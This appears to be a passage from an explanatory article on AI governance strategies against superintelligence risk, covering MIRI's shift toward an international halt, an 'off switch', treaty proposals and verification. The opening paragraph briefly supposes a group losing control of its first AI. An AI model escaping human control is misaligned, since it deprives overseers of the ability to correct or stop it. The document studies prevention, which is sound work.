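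The scenario assumes that the group has to hurry but doesn't show that this is likely. A group might have to hurry if, for example, it expected to lose control of its first AI. The shutdown could still count as a pivotal act, since everyone would otherwise almost certainly have died, but it wouldn't provide the practically unlimited time that Yudkowsky's fifty researchers have.

### Agreement between states

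States could also stop dangerous projects by agreement, without first having to build and control a powerful AI. In 2021 Ngo suggested monitoring all advanced AI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that weaker monitoring would fail once the knowledge had spread. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by the major powers would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

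The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, now puts an international halt first. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had once had much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of dangerous AI. It had since lost confidence that technical research would succeed in time, while the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it expected. It still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt a project or the whole field later. One staff member dissented and wanted to keep a strong focus on research, particularly technical work that supports regulation.

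MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to halt progress towards superintelligence while keeping today's beneficial uses of AI. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, because better methods could otherwise make up for a limit on computing. Abecassis, of MIRI's technical governance team, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition and gives examples of former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. *The Problem*, another MIRI statement, says the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all.

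MIRI has kept to this position. In June 2026, Anthropic expressed support for having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. *Announcing* (Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger, 2026), a MIRI newsletter, urged readers to take this opportunity to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. The following month, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report that recommends a deal between all the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. The report's plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

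Inspectors could check limits on large-scale training more easily than limits on research, because large data centres are hard to hide. A halt, like any other delay, would also need a second step. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading people, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. A commenter on MIRI's update thought uploading was many decades away, in which case the agreement would have to last at least that long.
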